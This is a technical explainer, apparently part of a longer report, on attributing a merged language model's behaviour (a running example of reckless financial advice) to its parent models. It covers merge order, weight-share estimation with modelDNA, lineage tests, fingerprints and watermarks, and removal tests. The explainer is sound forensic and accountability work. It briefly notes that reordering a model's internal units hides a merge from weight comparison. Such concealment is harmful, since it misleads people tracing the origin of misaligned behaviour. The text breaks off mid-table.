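$$\theta_A+\alpha_B(\theta_B-\theta_A)+\alpha_C(\theta_C-\theta_A)=\theta_0+(1-\alpha_B-\alpha_C)\tau_A+\alpha_B\tau_B+\alpha_C\tau_C$$

If B and C each have a coefficient of 0.4, parent A has an effective coefficient of 0.2, which does not appear in the file. If they each have 0.6, A's coefficient is −0.2, and the merge moves away from what A learned.

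According to kosti's blog post *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, the base model in SLERP is one of the two parents, and the interpolation factor runs from it to the other. Swapping the parents at a factor of 0.3 therefore reduces the original base model's share from roughly 70 per cent to roughly 30. At 0.5, the swap has no effect. To merge three models, a user can write both SLERP steps in one file with mergekit-multi, which lets later merges use the output of earlier ones. Arcee AI also provides versions of SLERP that merge more than two models at once, without separate steps.

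The choice of base model also affects vocabulary. When one parent lacks a token that another has, mergekit substitutes the base model's weights for that token, if the base has it. Under an older default, if the user specified neither a base nor a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), the merged model took the tokenizer of the first model on the list. List order therefore affects the merge in that case, though the effect is harmless when all the parents share a vocabulary.

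In PEFT, the user loads adapters one at a time, names each one, and then passes a list of names and a list of coefficients to the merging function. The example in Hugging Face's guide *Model merging* loads adapters for general instructions, database queries and advertising copy, in that order, but lists advertising before database queries for merging. This is harmless because the names identify the adapters. The coefficients, however, are matched to the names by position. In one of the guide's merges they are 2.0, 0.3 and 0.7, so swapping the last two names without swapping the numbers would raise the advertising adapter's coefficient from 0.3 to 0.7. A log of which adapters a program loaded is also poor evidence of what went into a merge, since the function merges only the adapters on its list.

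DARE's random deletions are another possible source of order effects. The pruning function in Hugging Face's *Model merge* reference takes the weights, the fraction to keep, the pruning method and a rescaling option, but no seed. A user who wants the same masks twice must control the program's random state outside the function. If the program draws each adapter's mask in turn from a single stream of random numbers, changing the list order gives each adapter a different mask even when the starting seed is the same. This is an inference from how such streams usually work, as neither the PEFT guide nor mergekit's README gives guidance on seeds.

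The two documents also give no guidance on merging repeatedly into low-precision weights, although mergekit lets users choose the number format for a merge. Repeated merging can lose small updates. Suppose a format can store a weight only in steps of 0.0002, and two parents each add 0.00008. Adding both at once gives 0.00016, which rounds up to one step. If the developer adds them in two stages and saves the result in that format each time, both updates round to zero. Swapping the parents makes no difference here, so the number of stages matters more than their order. The PEFT guide's example loads the base model in a 4-bit format but doesn't rewrite it, because it stores the merged result as a new adapter.

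When one adapter is trained on top of another, the result depends on the order of training. By default, one of a new adapter's two thin matrices starts at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide. If a developer folds adapter A into the base and then trains adapter B on the result, B learns a change relative to $\theta_0+\tau_A$ instead of $\theta_0$. Adding the two finished updates in either order gives the same weights, but training the adapters in the opposite order would probably have produced different updates. Removing A afterwards leaves B on a base it wasn't trained on, which resembles the fault in the wrong-base adapter that Aharon and colleagues found.

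### How much order matters in experiments

The largest reported effects on language models come from Bolton and colleagues, who worked with 85 specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. They merged three models at a time, with equal weights at each step. For each target task, a small trained network used measures of the models' similarity to predict which order would work well and which operator to use at each step. They then shuffled the models while keeping the sequence of operators the same.

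Each merge's score is on a scale from 0, the average performance of the two models from other fields, to 100, the performance of the specialist in the target task. A point is therefore one hundredth of the gap between those two levels rather than a point of accuracy. The chosen order scored higher than a random order by 47 points on code, 16 on maths, 11 on multilingual tasks and 21 on retrieval, in which a model draws on outside information.

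The gains probably overstate how much two arbitrary orders differ, because the comparison is between a deliberately good order and an average one, and the network had selected the operators to suit the good order. Part of the gain may also come simply from the specialist's larger share of the merge. In a chain of averages, a specialist's share is 1/2 if it is merged last and 1/3 on average over random orders, so putting the code specialist last should help with code even if order has no other effect.

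Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining*, measured the spread more directly by merging CLIP image classifiers in ten random orders. Average accuracy did not vary for weight averaging or task arithmetic, as expected from the algebra. With a chained version of TIES, accuracy on eight tasks averaged 49.0 per cent on the smallest model, with a standard deviation of 10.2 points across orders. The standard deviations were 3.7 and 7.0 points on two larger models, and all were below 2 points with 14 or 20 tasks, so the effect of order does not depend on the operator alone.

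OPCM, the method Tang and colleagues propose, varied by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. It removes the part of each new task vector that overlaps with the merge so far, and rescales the total to keep its distance from the base model steady. In the final formula, every parent's filtered task vector has the same multiplier, so merging a parent last doesn't increase its share. Order affects only what the filter removes.

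A different filter can make order matter a great deal, again with image models. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (Xia, 2026) finds the input directions on which each parent's task vector acts most strongly, then removes the part of every other task vector that acts on those directions. The joint form filters each of eight parents against the other seven, so the parents' order cannot affect the result. The sequential form filters each parent only against those before it. With eight directions per parent in each weight matrix, the joint form averaged 88.03 per cent accuracy and the sequential form 69.64 per cent.

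In the sequential form, the parents late in the order lost accuracy. The merged model scored 99.59 per cent on handwritten digits and 93.81 per cent on satellite images, which came early, but 51.14 per cent on car models and 36.14 per cent on scenes, which came late. The late tasks are harder, but that doesn't fully explain the losses, because plain task arithmetic scored 70.42 and 68.29 per cent on the same two. The sequential filter didn't delete more overall either, since the merged update kept 35.90 per cent of the parents' total size, against 33.44 per cent for the joint form. Xia instead attributes the losses to the filter's asymmetry. It removes the parts of late parents that overlap with early ones but leaves the early parents' overlap with late ones, which continues to interfere.

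The 18.4-point gap is between two methods, so it does not measure how much shuffling the parents would change the sequential form's average. The result also may not carry over to language models. On RoBERTa-large, a language model used here for text classification, even the joint form scored only 31.43, while task arithmetic with its coefficient tuned down to 0.2 scored 59.70.

Some direct evidence on merge order comes from language models that act as agents, taking several steps to complete a task. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *BACAM*, merged four specialists based on Qwen2.5-7B, for online shopping, tool use, search and household tasks in a text-based simulation. Their method adds one specialist at a time and learns from trial runs how far to move each weight towards the new specialist's value, so it is closer to training than the operators that use arithmetic alone. Across the four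 orders they tried, out of 24 possible, the average success rate ranged from 56.02 to 62.82 per cent.

Single abilities can change by much more than that 6.8-point range. Success at shopping varied by 20.40 points between orders, while success at search varied by 1.68. The first specialist mostly kept its ability. When shopping came first, its final score was 0.8 points below that of the shopping specialist alone. When shopping came later, the merged model was already 10.2 to 15 points below the specialist at the moment of merging. Checking only the average would miss most of this, so an investigator tracing one behaviour needs to measure it in each order.

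At the other extreme, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Data-Free Continual Model Merging for Whole-Slide Image Survival Analysis*, found that merge order had almost no effect. They merged four models that predict cancer patients' survival from tissue images, using six methods and three orders. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, each method's score varied by less than 0.01 across the orders. Three of the six methods could not have shown an order effect. Averaging and task arithmetic produce the same final model in any order, and so did TIES, because the researchers reapplied it to all the original task vectors at each step.

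The scores of those three methods can be used to measure noise. They still moved by up to about 0.001 between orders, which must come from rounding or from the evaluation, for instance the random sampling of image patches. OPCM's scores moved by about the same amount. The scores of DOP and NUFILT, two other methods that build on the previous merge, moved by up to 0.008, so order probably has a small but real effect on them.

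Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their choice of operator. Order has no effect when the software recombines all the original task vectors from scratch, and little effect when every parent keeps the same multiplier, as in OPCM. It matters more when each step halves the shares of the earlier parents or filters only the later ones. A chain of averages favours the last parent, whereas Xia's sequential filter and the agent-merging method tend to protect the first. There is therefore no general reason to suspect the last parent.

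The effect of order also depends on the tasks. The four survival models all did the same kind of job, and all six methods scored within about 0.02 of one another, so order could make little difference. Shopping and search, by contrast, require quite different behaviour from an agent. Many of the image experiments also gave each task its own output layer, which the merge did not change. A merged chatbot uses one output layer for everything, so conflicts between its parents may be harder to avoid. Small order effects in image models are therefore weak evidence that order is unimportant in a chatbot.

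### Blaming a parent in a stated order

If the parents were merged in a chain, a claim that the medical parent causes the reckless advice should also give the merge order and the operator and weights used at each step, because the claim may be true of one chain and false of another with the same parents. The Shapley value averages a parent's effect over every order in which the parents could join. This gives a single figure for the parent but hides any dependence on where it comes in the chain.

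For a chain of averages, the investigator can remove the ambiguity by rewriting the recipe as one weighted sum. For example, averaging the medical and code models equally, then averaging the result equally with the role-play model, gives shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The order of the terms in this sum does not matter. A claim about the medical parent can then state its share as one quarter, so readers can compare it with a merge where the same parent has a share of one half.

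SLERP and TIES chains do not reduce to fixed shares in this way, so the investigator has to build the alternative merge orders. Three parents with equal weights at each step give only three distinct chains to test. If all three merged models produce the advice to borrow against the house, the finding does not depend on order, at least for that operator and those weights. If the advice appears only when the medical parent comes last, the evidence supports the narrower claim that the medical parent contributes to the advice when it joins last.

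## Recovering parents and their shares from the weights

Without a merge recipe, an investigator has to estimate the parents and their shares from the merged weights, usually by comparing those weights with the weights of candidate models.

### How modelDNA estimates shares

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads only 100 to 300 MB of a model with 7 billion parameters, which fills about 15 GB. It reads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each weight matrix. The matrix's role in the network, its layer number and a fixed seed determine where the blocks lie, so the tool reads the same positions in every model of the same shape.

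Matching positions matter because most merging works number by number. If the merged weights are a weighted sum of the candidates' weights, the merged sample is the same weighted sum of the candidates' samples:

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Here $y$ is the list of numbers sampled from the merged model, $x_i$ is the list from candidate $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is that candidate's share. Least-squares regression finds the shares that minimise the total squared error.

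In this form the regression is unstable, because models tuned from one base have almost the same weights. Take two sampled weights from a merge of the medical and code parents:

| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Medical | 0.502 | 0.300 |
| Code | 0.500 | 0.304 |
| Merged | 0.501 | 0.301 |

An absurd mixture of 3 parts medical and −2 parts code gives 0.506 and 0.292, within about 3 per cent of the merged weights. When wrong mixtures fit this well, small errors can greatly change the estimated shares. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the plain regression's output as noise.

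Their remedy is to make the shares add up to one, with the base model included as a candidate. The base's share is then one minus all the others, and substituting that into the formula gives:

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_{i \geq 1} \alpha_i (x_i - x_0)$$

Every term is now a difference from the base $x_0$, so the regression runs on sampled task vectors. In the example, the medical task vector is (0.002, 0), the code one is (0, 0.004) and the merged one is (0.001, 0.001). The shares are therefore 0.5 for medical and 0.25 for code, which leaves 0.25 for the base. The absurd mixture would give (0.006, −0.008), which is far from the merged task vector. Real task vectors from separate training runs are also nearly perpendicular, so the regression can tell them apart.

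The constraint holds exactly for averaging and for task arithmetic, where the base's share is one minus the sum of the parents' coefficients. This share can be negative. For example, three parents with coefficients of 0.4 give the base a share of −0.2. SLERP on full weights is close enough to averaging that the constraint approximately holds. TIES and DARE don't produce an exact weighted sum, but Bin Adil and Aamir argue that their deviations average out over the sample, loosening the fit without biasing the shares. For DARE, this follows from the rescaling. It is less clear for TIES, which resolves sign conflicts by always discarding the values on one side, so a parent whose values are often discarded should get too small a share. The tool rejects merges that change the number of layers.

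### Tests against published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three models with known histories. One of them, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, is a SLERP merge of two Mistral fine-tunes. Its author published a mixing curve for the attention matrices, which runs from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, and a mirror-image curve for the MLP matrices (the other main part of each layer). Fitting each layer separately produced curves that correlated with the published ones at 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the MLP. The only visible MLP error was in the first layer, where the two parents have nearly the same weights and no method could tell their shares apart.

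A single fit over the whole model gave shares of 0.644 and 0.356, although both published curves average exactly one half. The gap arises because least squares gives more weight to the layers where the parents differ most. A single share for each parent may therefore be a poor summary when the recipe varies by layer, and an investigator should ask for the layer-by-layer curve.

Monarch-7B is a DARE-TIES merge of three parents with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published values, but the tool's verdict was "ambiguous". The tool bases its verdict on the gain, which is the fraction of the best single candidate's fitting error that disappears when the other candidates are added. The gain is near 1 for an exact merge and around 0.4 for a merge that was later fine-tuned. It is around 0.25 even for an unmerged sibling of one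 candidate, because adding an irrelevant second candidate always improves the fit a little. The tool therefore requires a gain of 0.30 to call a model a merge. NeuralPipe reached 0.78, but Monarch reached only 0.219 because DARE had added random noise about as large as the task vectors.

Two of Monarch's parents also have task vectors with a correlation of 0.987. Correlated candidates are hard to separate because moving share from one to the other barely changes the fit. A correlation of $r$ between two candidates multiplies the standard error of each share by $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is about 6 here. With half a million samples and noise as large as the task vectors, the error is still only about 0.009, close to what the test found. A correlation of 0.9999 would raise it to about 0.1. The tool prints a warning when the correlation exceeds 0.95.

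Monarch is probably an easy test for TIES, too. Parents this similar seldom change the same weight in opposite directions, so the sign election had little to discard. One such merge is weak evidence that the method works on TIES merges of medical, code and role-play models.

The third model, AlphaMonarch-7B, is a fine-tune of Monarch. When the list contained Monarch and two decoys, the fit gave Monarch a share of 1.000 and reported a single parent. When Monarch was missing from the list, the fit shifted weight onto the grandparents, as with the 0.44 mentioned earlier.

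If the investigator leaves out a parent, its share shows up in the estimates for the base, the other parents or both. Suppose the medical, code and role-play parents each have a share of one third, their task vectors are equally long, and the investigator leaves out the role-play model. If the role-play task vector is perpendicular to the other two, their estimates stay at one third and the base appears to hold the missing third. If it has a cosine of 0.3 with the medical task vector alone, the medical estimate rises by $0.3 \times \frac{1}{3} = 0.1$, to 0.43. If the merge was an average, an unexplained share for the base is therefore a warning that the list of parents is incomplete. This doesn't necessarily hold under task arithmetic, where the base can have a share of its own.

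Besides these three decompositions, Bin Adil and Aamir ran the tool's simpler lineage test on a benchmark of 15 models and 8 candidate bases. The test identified the right base for all 13 models that they scored and made no false matches among 107 wrong pairings. Because the sample is small, the true false-match rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. Bin Adil and Aamir also left out wrong parents from the same model family, since those share ancestry, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the tool can tell a parent from its sibling, which an investigator of a merge needs to do.

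Someone who wants to hide a merge can also defeat the comparison by reordering the network's internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing what the model does. When Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reordered Qwen2.5-7B this way in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, the cosine similarity between its old and new weights fell to 0.09. Reordering does not affect one of modelDNA's signals, which is based on the singular values of the weight matrices. That signal can still be used to identify the family, but the regression on matched positions no longer works.

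### Which of two models came first

A cosine between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which one came from the other. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, add a third model from the same family, the witness $W$. They stand at one model, the anchor $A$, and measure the angle between the direction to the other model $B$ and the direction to the witness:

$$\text{overlap}(A; B, W) = \frac{(\theta_B - \theta_A)\cdot(\theta_W - \theta_A)}{\lVert \theta_B - \theta_A\rVert\,\lVert \theta_W - \theta_A\rVert}$$

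They compute this for each weight matrix and average the results, then repeat the calculation with $B$ as the anchor. The anchor with the lower overlap is the predicted parent. When the anchor is a base model, the directions to two of its fine-tunes are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is close to 0. If one of the fine-tunes is the anchor instead, the directions to the base and to the other fine-tune overlap because both partly reverse the anchor's own update. This overlap is 0.71 if the two fine-tunes' updates are perpendicular and equally long. On real language models, the average overlap was 0.02 with the parent as the anchor and 0.55 with the child.

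The rule works when $\rho < \lambda/2$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the child's update and the witness's, and $\lambda$ is the length of the child's update divided by the length of the witness's. On 176 language models in 16 families, it gave the right direction in 1,469 of 1,542 tests with a single witness, or 95.3 per cent. An older rule, which takes the model with the smaller weights as the parent, was right 76.9 per cent of the time. Averaging over all available witnesses raised the new rule's accuracy to 99.4 per cent.

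All 73 errors occurred where the condition fails. In one group, three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B had almost identical updates. In another, the weights of a fine-tune of a small model had changed so little that one witness's update was about 114,000 times longer than its own. The answers used for scoring came from Hugging Face model pages, so the score measures agreement with what developers declared.

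The method assumes that each child has one parent, but a merge has several. Li and colleagues merged pairs of siblings with TIES and SLERP, and tested only whether the method could tell that the merge came after the common base. With one witness, it was right 95.7 to 97.0 per cent of the time. This is unsurprising, because relative to the base a merge looks like another fine-tune. Li and colleagues did not test whether the method could tell which came first, a merge or one of its parents.

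The formula suggests that Witness Overlap would often get this direction backwards. Suppose the merge is the plain average of the medical and code parents, their task vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, and the witness is an unrelated sibling. The overlap is 0.5 at the medical parent and 0 at the merge, so the rule wrongly identifies the merge as the parent of the medical model. This happens because the average lies closer to the base than either parent does, and the other models spread out from it much as they do from the base. Using the code parent or the base as the witness gives the same wrong answer. With task arithmetic at a coefficient of 1 for each parent, the overlaps are 0 at the medical parent and 0.58 at the merge, which gives the right answer. The result changes from wrong to right at coefficients of about 0.7. Witness Overlap can place a merge below its base, but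 it isn't reliable for deciding whether the medical model went into the merge or came out of it.

### Similarity scores for every parent

Fingerprinting methods reduce each model to a compact description and score how alike two descriptions are. Several groups have tried them on EvoLLM-JP-7B, the model that Akiba and colleagues merged from one Japanese and two mathematical parents. *AttnDiff* gives these scores for three methods:

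| Method | What it compares | Shisa Gamma (Japanese) | WizardMath | Abel (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights themselves | 0.9992 | 0.9990 | 0.9989 |
| REEF | Internal activity on the same prompts | 0.9635 | 0.9526 | 0.9374 |
| AttnDiff | How attention shifts when one word changes | 0.9726 | 0.9561 | 0.9996 |

Every method gives every parent a high score, as expected. The scores can't be used to rank the parents, though, because AttnDiff puts Abel first and REEF puts it last. When Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison, AttnDiff scored all three parents between 0.994 and 0.997, so most of the gap between them disappeared. Their own method, TrFP, which records how strongly each layer changes the model's internal state, scored the three between 0.800 and 0.810. *FNF* (2026), which compares groups of neurons that become active together, also matched the merge to its parents.

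A high similarity score doesn't show that a model was a parent, because the score mostly reflects the shared base. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared Mistral-7B with an ordinary fine-tune of it and with a merge from the same family. Their fingerprint, built from the singular values of the attention weights, gave 0.9760 for the fine-tune and 0.9759 for the merge. PCS gave 0.9999 and 0.9997. A Mistral fine-tune that wasn't used in the merge would presumably score about as high as a real parent.

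Some methods may not even identify a model's family. Tang and colleagues tested 14 source models against 56 candidates from seven families. Unrelated pairs had average similarity scores of 0.728 with REEF and 0.751 with AttnDiff, and at a cut-off of 0.5, REEF classified every unrelated pair as related. This is partly because both methods use CKA, a similarity measure that gives inflated scores when there are few prompts and many internal dimensions. With 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976, and a corrected version of CKA reduced that to 0.001. But even with the correction, the internal activity of unrelated pretrained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80, probably because models trained on similar text develop similar internal patterns.

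*AttnDiff* reports scores below 0.22 for unrelated models, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.751. Different prompts and models may explain some of the gap. Until someone explains the rest, a score of 0.8 from this method is weak evidence of ancestry. TrFP separated all related pairs from unrelated ones in the same test, and the unrelated pairs averaged 0.248, but it also shows only whether two models are related.

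### Testing through the model's answers

If the merged model is available only through an online service, the investigator has no weights to compare. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same short prompts to the suspect and to a candidate parent, and count how often both choose the same next token:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right]$$

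Here $f$ is the candidate, $g$ is the suspect, and $T$ is the number of prompts. The test avoids prompts with an obvious continuation, since any two models would agree on those. No fixed level of agreement proves descent, so the test also measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of unrelated control models. The candidate passes only if its agreement with the suspect is significantly higher than that of every control.

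On more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the test's matches were correct, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true matches. Li and colleagues ran it on their own collection, where 99.3 per cent of its matches were correct and it found 91.3 per cent of the true ones. The test picks only the most similar candidate, so it suits a model fine-tuned from one parent better than a merge, which has several.

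*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that returns a set of candidates instead. It tests whether any candidate is significantly closer to the suspect model than the average candidate. If one is, the procedure moves the closest candidate into the set and repeats the test on the rest, until none is. With enough prompts, the set contains all the true ancestors with a probability the user chooses, such as 95 per cent. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96 per cent of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

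Those small sets depended on an easy list of candidates. The ancestors came from fine-tuning chains, where each model descends from the one before it, and the other candidates were unrelated. A realistic list for a merge is full of siblings from the same base. Siblings are closer to the suspect than unrelated models are, so the procedure would tend to add them to the set. The set would still meet the guarantee, which is only that no true ancestor is missing, but it would be less useful. A set of 20 Mistral fine-tunes does little to narrow down which model supplied the bad financial advice.

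### Marks planted by the owner

An owner can make later identification easier by planting a mark before release. In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, He and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of mark, a fingerprint and a watermark, on the chat version of Llama 2, which they then merged with WizardMath. The fingerprint was a set of 8 secret prompts that the owner had trained the model to answer with a fixed phrase. The watermark relied on rounding, so the model behaved normally when loaded in 8-bit form but produced a sentence announcing the watermark at full precision.

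The table gives the percentage of checks that still detected the mark, by the marked parent's share of the merge:

| Mark and operator | Share 0.1 | Share 0.3 | Share 0.5 | Share 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, task arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Watermark, TIES | 0 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| Fingerprint, task arithmetic | 0 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Fingerprint, TIES | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Cong and colleagues conclude that fingerprints survive merging and watermarks do not. That holds for the merges they counted as successful, which kept at least 70 per cent of both parents' abilities, but not for every merge they tested. Under task arithmetic, the fingerprint vanished once the marked parent's share fell to 0.3. The watermark survived one operator, DARE followed by TIES, where 98.5 per cent of checks detected it at equal shares. But that merged model scored only 6 per cent on maths, because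 it kept printing the watermark sentence instead of an answer.

Later tests mostly confirm that a fingerprint's survival depends on its design, the marked parent's share and the merge operator. *CTCC* (2025) found that fingerprints faded as that share fell, and that the HashChain fingerprint failed even at 80 per cent in a merge of Llama 2 with WizardMath. *DNF* (2026) found that HashChain survived better on Mistral, though it had largely gone by a share of 50 per cent under task arithmetic and 60 per cent under TIES. The fingerprint that Cong and colleagues tested survived better than HashChain, which *DNF* attributes to its use of rare tokens that ordinary training seldom touches, where HashChain uses natural-sounding prompts.

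Newer designs survive merging better still. *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints* (2025) planted the fingerprint through a LoRA adapter and found that it lasted better than one planted by direct training under four merge operators. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) measured how many bits of a hidden message survived a merge. With DARE and task arithmetic, 69 per cent of the bits were correct at a share of 0.1, where guessing would give about 50, and 99 per cent were correct at equal shares. With DARE and TIES, about 99 per cent or more were correct at every share tested.

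An owner who planted no fingerprint in a model can search for unusual prompts to which it already gives a particular answer. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested this by blending the base and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B in varying proportions. Its method identified the blend perfectly at every proportion, while an older method, TRAP, fell to chance. The test is fairly easy because the chat version is descended from the base, and it gives little evidence about how the method would perform on a merge of three specialised siblings.

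A surviving mark is good evidence of lineage, and better than a similarity score, because an unmarked sibling won't give the secret answer. A missing mark doesn't rule out a parent, since a parent with a share of 0.3 can lose its mark completely. The strength of the mark doesn't indicate the share either. In tests by Cong and colleagues, a detection rate of 100 per cent meant a share of at least 0.6 under task arithmetic, but could mean 0.3 under TIES.

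### From a share to a cause

Planted fingerprints also show that a parent's share is not enough to predict whether the merged model will inherit its behaviour. Only one parent learned the secret answer, so the source of that behaviour is known. With that parent at a share of 0.3, the merged model gives the secret answer to none of the 8 prompts under task arithmetic, but to all 8 under TIES.

The same applies to the reckless advice about the redundancy payment. modelDNA fits the merged weights without using any prompt about money, so even correct shares for the medical, code and role-play parents would not show where the advice came from.

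A behaviour can also come from a model that has no share in the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may learn the teacher's behaviour, but it receives none of the teacher's weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir state that no comparison of weights can detect the link. FuseLLM-7B's developers, for example, started from Llama 2 and trained it on the predictions of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. *AttnDiff* reports that the cosine similarity of FuseLLM-7B's weights is 0.9997 with Llama 2's, 0.02 with OpenLLaMA's and 0.00 with MPT's.

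The AttnDiff paper reports scores of 0.80 and 0.79 for those two teachers and counts both as detected. But Tang and colleagues found an average score of 0.751 for unrelated models, so the method may not have detected either teacher. If the role-play parent learned its swagger from text that a fourth model wrote, even a perfect analysis of the merged weights would identify only the three parents, not the fourth model.

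## Removal tests: taking one parent out

A parent's share of the weights doesn't show what the parent does, so an investigator who can rebuild the merge will usually remove the parent and measure the behaviour again. There are at least four ways to remove a parent, and the same parent can look responsible for the behaviour under one and irrelevant under another. For example, the merged model might stop telling people to borrow against their homes when the medical parent is removed one way, but continue when it is removed another way.

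### Four ways to remove a parent

- Fixed re-merge: build the merge again without the parent and keep every other coefficient as it was.
- Rescaled re-merge: build it again without the parent and raise the other coefficients to the total that the operator requires, which is one for an average.
- Subtraction: take the finished merge and subtract the parent's task vector, multiplied by its coefficient.
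- Replacement: build the merge again with a harmless parent in the same place, at the same coefficient and with a task vector of the same size.

The weight from the earlier TIES example shows how these compare. The medical parent's update is +3, and the code and role-play parents' updates are −2 each. The table shows the merged update before and after removing the role-play parent, assuming the replacement parent doesn't change this weight.

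| Procedure | Task arithmetic, coefficient 1 | Average, one third each | TIES, coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all three parents) | −1 | −0.33 | −2 |
| Fixed re-merge | +1 | +0.33 | +3 |
| Rescaled re-merge | +1 | +0.5 | +3 |
| Subtraction | +1 | +0.33 | 0 |
| Replacement | +1 | +0.33 | +3 |

All four agree under task arithmetic, because the coefficients don't need to sum to a fixed total and so nothing is rescaled. Under averaging, the rescaled re-merge gives a different answer, because the coefficients of the medical and code parents each rise from a third to a half. Subtracting from an average also requires scaling the task vector by its coefficient. Subtracting the whole role-play task vector gives +1.67, which pushes the model away from role-play instead of just removing it.

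Subtraction fails under TIES because the finished weight never contained the role-play parent's full update. Subtracting that update leaves 0, which no TIES merge of the medical and code parents would give. Using a replacement parent is risky here too, because the replacement takes part in the sign election. If its update to this weight were −1.5 instead of 0, the elected sign would be negative and the merged update would be −1.75 instead of +3. Such close elections may be common. In *Souper-Model*, Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues (2026) compared the task vectors of three models trained to call software functions. They found that one parent disagreed in sign with the other two at 53 per cent of the active weights, and at 82 per cent among the largest tenth of the updates.

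Subtraction works poorly after DARE as well. At a drop rate of 0.9, DARE turns each update $\tau$ into either 0 or $10\tau$, so subtracting $\tau$ leaves $-\tau$ nine times in ten and $9\tau$ otherwise. The remainder averages zero, but its typical size (root mean square) is three times that of the original update. An investigator who knows the random seed can avoid this by subtracting exactly what DARE added. For a layer stack, only replacement makes sense, because other layers have to take the place of those removed.

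Rescaling can change whether a parent looks necessary. Suppose a developer merges two careless parents at a weight of 0.5 each, and the merged model gives reckless advice whenever the total weight of careless parents exceeds 0.6. A fixed re-merge without one parent leaves the other at 0.5, so the advice becomes sound and the removed parent looks necessary. A rescaled re-merge raises the other to 1, so the advice stays reckless and the removed parent looks unnecessary. The two misaligned adapters that Zhou and Rodolà merged behaved much like this.

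Both conclusions are correct, but they describe different models. The rescaled re-merge is probably the model the developer would have released without that parent. The fixed re-merge isolates the effect of the parent's update by keeping everything else the same. A claim that removing the medical parent "fixed" the advice should therefore name the procedure and list the other parents' coefficients after the removal.

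Removing a parent in a fixed re-merge brings the model closer to the base, and some behaviours may depend more on how far the weights have moved than on what any parent learned. Replacing the parent with a harmless one whose task vector is the same size keeps the distance roughly the same, provided the new vector overlaps with the others about as much as the old one did. Random noise of the same size is a poor substitute for a trained parent, because in tests by Zhu and colleagues it hardly interacted with a code adapter.

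### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parents, and let $v(S)$ be the measured behaviour of a merge built from the parents in set $S$, such as its proportion of reckless replies. The plain removal test gives a parent's leave-one-out value:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This measures parent $i$ only in the company of all the others. The Shapley value measures the difference that the parent makes to every possible set of the others:

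$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The formula averages the differences over all sets of a given size, then averages over the sizes. The Shapley values of all the parents add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the total difference between the merge and the base model. Leave-one-out values need not add up to this total.

With two parents, A and B, the Shapley value of A is the average of two differences:

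$$\phi_A = \frac{1}{2}\left[v(A) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \frac{1}{2}\left[v(AB) - v(B)\right]$$

Suppose first that either parent alone is enough to make the model reckless, so $v$ is 0 for the base model and 1 for A, for B and for both together. Removing either parent changes nothing, so both leave-one-out values are 0. The Shapley value of A is half of 1 plus half of 0, or ½, and B's is the same.

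Now suppose the behaviour needs both parents, so $v$ is 1 only when both are present. Removing either one stops the behaviour, so both leave-one-out values are 1. The Shapley value of A is the average of 0 and 1, which is again ½.

The Shapley values are therefore identical in two situations that call for opposite repairs. When either parent suffices, the developer must remove both. When the behaviour needs both, removing one is enough. The interaction term that Ji and colleagues defined for a model's loss tells the cases apart when applied to the behaviour:

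$$I_{AB} = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$$

| Situation | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either parent suffices | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | −1 |
| The behaviour needs both | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | +1 |
| Each parent adds half | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0 |
| Only A matters | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| The base model already does it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out (LOO) can't distinguish two parents that can each produce the behaviour alone from two that don't contribute to it, because both parents score 0 in either case. For two parents, $\phi_A = \text{LOO}_A - \frac{1}{2}I_{AB}$, where $\phi_A$ is parent A's Shapley value and $I_{AB}$ is the interaction between the parents, so any two of these figures determine the third.

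With more parents, leave-one-out can mislead in subtler ways. Suppose an investigator builds all eight combinations of the medical, code and role-play parents and finds these rates of reckless advice:

| Parents in the merge | Reckless replies (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 |
| Medical | 30 |
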